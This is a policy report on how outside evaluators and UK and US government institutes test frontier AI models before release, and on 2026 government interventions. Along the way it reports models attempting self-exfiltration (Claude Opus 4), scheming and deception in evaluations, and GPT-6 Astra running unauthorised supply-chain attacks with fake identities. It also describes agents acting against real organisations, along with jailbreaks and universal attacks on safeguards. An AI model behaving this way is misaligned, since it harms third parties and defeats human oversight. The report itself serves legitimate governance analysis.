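A company's internal testers may also be only advisers. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 4 would generally carry on once it believed it had begun to copy itself out of the company's servers. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company judged the risk acceptable because it trusted its security to stop a real attempt.

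There is also some doubt about what tests like Apollo's measure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Anthropic also pointed out artificial details in Apollo's scenarios, such as a business called "SocialMedia Co.". Apollo's comparison with earlier models answers part of this criticism, because an unrealistic test can still show that a new model behaves worse than an old one. Anthropic called the increase since its previous model "highly concerning". However, the test can't show how often the model would deceive someone in ordinary use.

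### Advice on a method and decisions on a release

OpenAI has documented its response to outside advice most fully for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. According to the system card, attackers can retrain such a model after release, and OpenAI can then neither add safeguards nor withdraw it. OpenAI therefore retrained the model before release, as an attacker might, to see whether it could become highly dangerous in biology or hacking.

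Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response. It also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, a voluntary form of "comply or explain". Both here and in the impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, there is good evidence that the reviewers improved the analysis, but much less that they changed the model or the law itself.

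METR's pre-release work is harder to judge in this way. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and a third private evaluator, Pattern Labs, among those it had worked with, and gave its model o3 as an example. OpenAI also says that outside assessments have influenced its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name any release it delayed or cancelled because of one. Another difficulty is that a time horizon is a measurement, with no recommendation for a developer to follow or reject.

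Companies publish some results late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism over delayed or missing model cards for their latest models. Outside evaluators may still have tested a model that has no card, but customers cannot see whether anyone gave a warning, and a confidentiality clause may prevent an evaluator from telling them.

Even a published test may not cover the version that customers receive. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 did not, and the same problem arose in 2026 with GPT-5.5, when the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

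Developers sometimes change their release plans without outside advice. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

If an outside evaluator had advised against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week that OpenAI shelved it, the decision would have looked like strong evidence of the evaluator's influence, although OpenAI's own tests might have been sufficient. The evidence would be more convincing if a company delayed a release after its own tests were reassuring but an outsider's were not. Claude Opus 4 does not meet this standard, because Anthropic's staff and Apollo had found much the same thing. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also an imperfect baseline, because OpenAI was by then under heavy outside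 pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

### Dependence on access and future work

METR's investigation of that attack illustrates how much evaluators depend on their hosts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

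An evaluator that fears losing its access might soften its conclusions or avoid the questions most likely to cause trouble. Readers could hardly detect this, because a softened report looks like a report on a fairly safe model.

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce, propose several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would face a waiting period. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The co-authors who work for evaluators know these problems first-hand, but their employers would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

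The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, which the authors want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors think that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

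The levels could also help evaluators get access. If level 2 required staff interviews and training records, a developer that refused them could not claim to have passed a level 2 audit. Evaluators would have less to negotiate each time, although the developer could still choose a lower level or no audit.

Even with the common fund described earlier, each developer could still decide whether to give an evaluator access. An evaluator would probably need fixed access rights as well as independent funding, because with access rights alone it could still depend on developers for money.

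### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The voluntary White House accord later that month also encouraged using outside evaluators.

The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. This is a reasonable concern, but evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

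Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports and would redact only confidential information.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

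By mid-October Anthropic had also given a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, but said that six people could not audit a frontier developer. They would have as much to read as employees do and would also have to design their own tests. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that he has a point, since more access without more staff can leave an evaluator dependent on AI agents to read the evidence.

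OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Substantive talks only with pre-approved employees, unless OpenAI is informed |
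| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

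These terms give evaluators much less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

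The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but gave way in negotiations with OpenAI, which acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the arrangements would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, even employees on the approved list may say less to an evaluator after seeing colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute.

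The rules on publication seem to have improved since 2025. The contract terms that OpenAI published that year made the agreement itself confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that, under the new pilot, Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

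At the beginning of December, it was too early to expect final reports from the two OpenAI assessments with a stated length. Apollo's team of six had four months, which would end around mid-March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week project. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work early in 2027, when Transluce would receive information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

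## Government testing by agreement in the UK and the US

Two government institutes also test AI models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Both have public money and can draw on their governments' security agencies, but they cannot stop a release, and like private evaluators they depend on developers for early access.

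### The agreements

UK AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's list of updates. Its first tests covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards, and it has since added tests of whether models sabotage safety research and how they influence people. On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

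CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that these would give it access to new models before and after release. According to Tech Monitor, it planned to work with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements therefore provided from the start for the institute to advise the companies, not to approve their models.

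The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, which later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements support information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The government can learn from a test how American models compare with Chinese ones without any change to the model tested.

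The first named models that the two institutes tested jointly were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes called both evaluations "pre-deployment" but published them on 19 November and 18 December 2024, when both models were already on the market, so customers couldn't use the results to decide whether to trust the models at launch. The companies may have learned something earlier in private, but there is no sign in the public timeline that either release changed.

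### From finding to repair

Much better evidence came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws the institutes had found and what the companies had done about them.

The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons, looking for universal attacks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes four rounds of testing and patching, which began on an older model with an earlier set of safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI had patched all seven by the launch on 17 July. However, OpenAI had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI for more testing, so at launch the public had to rely on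 OpenAI's claim that the patches worked.

CAISI had early access to the same product, which helped it understand how the system was built, but it attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them, but it then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. It reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

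Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the institutes tested the classifiers with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, and in one case redesigned the safeguards because a patch for a single attack would have left similar attacks possible.

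| Finding | Tester | Repair | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards | UK AISI | OpenAI patched all seven | Before |
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | After |
| More than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's safeguards, May to August 2025, probably including the seven above | UK AISI | OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers | Some before; OpenAI does not date the rest |
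| Several weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers | Both | Anthropic patched some and redesigned its safeguards after one discovery | Anthropic does not date each repair |

These repairs are easier to connect to the institutes than changes in a bill are to an adviser, because a company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, while a minister can have many reasons for moving an end date. Someone else might have found the same flaws, though. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety also attacked ChatGPT Agent before release, as did the research group FAR.AI, which found three partial weaknesses.

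Unlike real attackers, UK AISI could read the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and did not risk being banned, because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped UK AISI find more flaws, but OpenAI thinks malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of them. Repairing those flaws may therefore have prevented less harm than the number of repairs suggests.

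Most of the evidence comes from companies describing a partnership they were pleased with. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The companies' accounts are still believable, since both admit that outsiders broke safeguards the companies had designed.

Under the earlier rule, repairs like these usually have a high D and a low C, because a company doesn't want strangers taking over its customers' accounts and can often fix the problem without postponing anything. Neither company says that a finding from the institutes delayed a launch. The repairs are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if an institute advised it not to release a model.

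Safeguards have improved more generally. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal attack rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute presumably contributed to this improvement, but developers also had their own reasons to improve.

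### What forty evaluations can mean

NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many had led to a change.

The number of changes could be much lower than 40. An evaluation may find nothing wrong, or may measure a capability without recommending anything, and several evaluations may cover successive versions of one model. The total also seems to include tests done after release, too late to affect the launch. But a single round of testing can produce several repairs, as UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent did. The count measures CAISI's activity and is weak evidence that its influence was either large or small.

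Outsiders also cannot check most of the 40. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are public. CAISI has published some others, including one on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it has reportedly since stopped publishing reports.

UK AISI publishes more, but selectively. By 26 October 2026, its blog had six posts that each covered tests of one named model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. It had tested three of the six jointly with its US counterpart. Other posts, such as one on misalignment in three versions of Claude, combine results from several models, so the total number of models with public results may be higher.

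### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, citing the model's skill at hacking. According to Airbus Protect (2026), the company gave access to a limited group of partners who would use the model for defence, under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

UK AISI published its own results about a week later. It had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still rising when the model reached the test's limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

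AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already advancing rapidly. But Quinn points out in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The restriction can't be attributed to UK AISI. Anthropic announced it before the institute's results were public, based on its own claims about the model. The institute may have shared its findings privately beforehand, but they were mixed enough that a company could also have cited them to justify releasing the model.

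The evaluation was more useful to people outside the company that developed Mythos Preview, because UK AISI had no model to sell. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, so sceptics had reason to wonder how much of the developer's claim was marketing. UK AISI's results supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at long attacks, but not the strongest claims about what it could do to a real, well-defended company.

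### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. UK AISI had tested the model before the release but did not publish its report until 28 September.

The tests checked whether the model would follow its instructions during a hacking exercise. In some runs it instead carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping harmful code into software that other people's programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented fake identities and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

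All of this happened in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. UK AISI said the main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of the simulation. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

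These results appear to conflict with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because a hacking exercise gives a model many more opportunities to attack someone than ordinary coding does. A customer who read only OpenAI's overall comparison would be misled about how Astra behaves when it is asked to hack into systems.

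The public had some warning before 28 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the system card described independent tests with much the same results, though the launch announcement did not mention them. Anyone who read the card could have learned about the behaviour on the first day, but UK AISI published its own account after rollout had begun.

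OpenAI took precautions that would help with the problem UK AISI had found. It monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have the model use tools, which takes considerable computing power. But it says that it based this monitoring on a system it already used internally, and that it tightened its internal controls after the attack on Hugging Face. It also says its own investigation led it to conclude that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its safety policy requires the strongest protections, and it lists the attacks that persuaded it. UK AISI's results may have strengthened the argument for monitoring, but no decision about Astra can be confidently traced to them.

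The same goes for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved at about the same time after its own tests.

### Warnings for everyone else

An evaluation can also be useful when the developer does nothing. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In early December it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

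The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, that UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models' safeguards were also off. But a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could afford to fail many times.

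The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, responded by advising organisations to reassess their resilience and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Because the report was published rather than sent only to OpenAI, these organisations can act on the result whether or not OpenAI changes its models. Public testing is therefore useful even when it doesn't influence a release.

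### The case for confidential access

Companies give the institutes material that they would be unlikely to give to someone who might publish it. OpenAI let UK AISI test unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and read its internal policies on biological misuse. Anthropic gave both institutes details of how its safeguards worked and a list of known weaknesses, so that they could search where they were most likely to find flaws. Some of this material would also help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep it private at least until the company has fixed the flaws.

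Another advantage of testing by agreement is speed. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week during the summer of 2025, and Anthropic at times kept channels open for daily communication. A regulator that had to issue formal findings and allow time for a reply would struggle to complete four rounds of testing and patching before a launch.

Governments also have information about weapons and hostile states that private testers do not. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and it convenes a group of experts from across government who give regular feedback. These experts could contribute little if CAISI had to publish everything.

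### The case against it

Companies choose whether to cooperate and what to show. The US announcements of 2024 and May 2026, for instance, cover five developers and do not mention Meta. A company that distrusts the institute or has something to hide can decline to take part. This matters less for models that anyone can download, because testing them does not require the developer's permission. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of one such model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

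UK AISI's access to frontier models depends on the US government as well as on foreign companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US from seeing these models. By 12 October 2026, UK AISI was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said this followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

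If the results stay private, nobody outside can tell whether a company ignored a serious warning. The institutes, like private evaluators, may also soften their findings to keep their access. CAISI is especially open to this suspicion because the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main government contact for testing, so it has to maintain good relations with the companies it examines. Publishing a summary once a flaw is fixed would answer part of the objection without helping attackers. The posts from 2025 show that companies can accept this, though the companies wrote those posts themselves and did so by choice.

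In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A later post identified Mythos 5 as the model behind a supply-chain attack in the incident. The institute published an incident report and has since changed its security arrangements. It deserves credit for making the incident public, but a less open institute with the same agreements might not have disclosed it.

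### A statutory footing for the British institute

The British government has been cautious about giving its institute a basis in law. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The legal changes he discussed were mainly amendments to a cyber security bill on reporting incidents and near misses. He urged developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but did not make this a requirement.

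Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an attack. UK AISI would have more resources from the extra £120 million later that month, but would still have to ask for access.

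Some members of parliament want to go much further. In September, Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the development of systems that might lead to it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Taylor writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that UK AISI is "treading a delicate path" as such demands grow.

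A statute could protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, though a statute did not save the Office of Technology Assessment. It could also give the institute a right to test models before their UK release, which would address selective participation. Since most leading developers are American, the government would probably have to enforce that right by restricting sales in Britain, and a developer might respond by launching there later. The right to receive a model would not necessarily include the weekly meetings and internal documents that helped UK AISI in 2025, so Parliament would have to require those too or hope that companies kept offering them. A statute could also let the institute block a release, which would make its review binding rather than advisory.

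## US government intervention in model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. No federal law required permission to release an AI model, so the government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

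### A voluntary review

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June deals mostly with cybersecurity. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework that would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
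2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

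The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but not at hacking would fall outside the framework. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials think a model is too dangerous to release, so under its terms they can only advise.

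The same section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another clause preserves their existing powers under other laws. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing anyway, because that would have required authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

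Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May Trump abandoned a draft order with a 90-day review, and that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Mondaq describes the final figure as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. A shorter review also makes it easier for developers to join a voluntary scheme, since delay is probably the main drawback for them.

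BGR found one other notable change from the May draft. The signed order also required the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who soon had a much larger role.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

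| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials at the Commerce Department |
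| 26 June | Lutnick allowed selected partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even an employee in its American offices. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so the restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans.

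Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense because officials can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim controls power before.

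Mayer Brown questions whether these powers covered the case. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick had also imposed a worldwide restriction because of a risk tied to particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

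### A disputed jailbreak

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

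Anthropic thought this trivial. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If this is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, but the cybersecurity executives who signed the open letter also thought the threat was overstated.

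The best argument for the government is that only Fable 5's safeguards stood between the public and a model that Anthropic itself considers the best at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small flaw in those safeguards might indicate larger ones. But when Anthropic disabled the models, it had received only verbal evidence of a single narrow technique.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

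- how much the attacker gains beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. It might raise more concern on the last, since asking a model to fix some code is not an obscure idea. A company and a government could therefore agree on all four scores and still disagree about the response if one cared mainly about the attacker's gain and the other about how quickly the technique might spread.

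Amazon was not an independent assessor, because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is one of the company's partners in Project Glasswing. Independent assessment of Fable 5 before the launch did not lead to a ban. UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The binding decision came three days after release and followed a report from another company.

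Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

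Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives CAISI a much smaller part. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Anthropic's account partly supports this version. Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original safeguards, its advice can't have done much to support the ban.

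### What the government obtained

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition.

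Anthropic announced more detailed promises the same day. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint work. Some of this continued the testing that Anthropic had agreed to in 2024, so not all of it resulted from the suspension.

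The suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When UK AISI found universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI had its own reasons to repair the safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, considered the behaviour that Amazon had found to be routine defensive work and would probably have left it alone. In the earlier rule, D was therefore close to zero, and the change came almost entirely from the threat of intervention.

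This is stronger evidence of influence than most advisory bodies can offer, but the influence may have done little good. If weaker models can do the same things, it made Anthropic's product more irritating for customers without making anyone safer.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It had shown officials its launch plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and they had asked it to start with a limited preview. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the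 next day.

OpenAI described the preview as a "short-term step". Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". But on the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI had called for compulsory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The company could consistently support a legal duty to undergo testing and dislike having to wait for officials to decide under rules that did not yet exist.

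No finding by UK AISI or CAISI is known to have delayed a launch, but this request did, although it carried no legal penalty. The suspension of Fable 5 two weeks earlier may explain why. Suppose that a forced withdrawal would harm a developer ten times as much as a short delay. If nothing else matters, the developer should agree to the delay once it thinks that refusing carries more than a 10 per cent chance of a forced withdrawal. Before 12 June, a developer could reasonably have put the chance much lower, because the government had never forced a withdrawal, but after that date it would have been reckless to do so.

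Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

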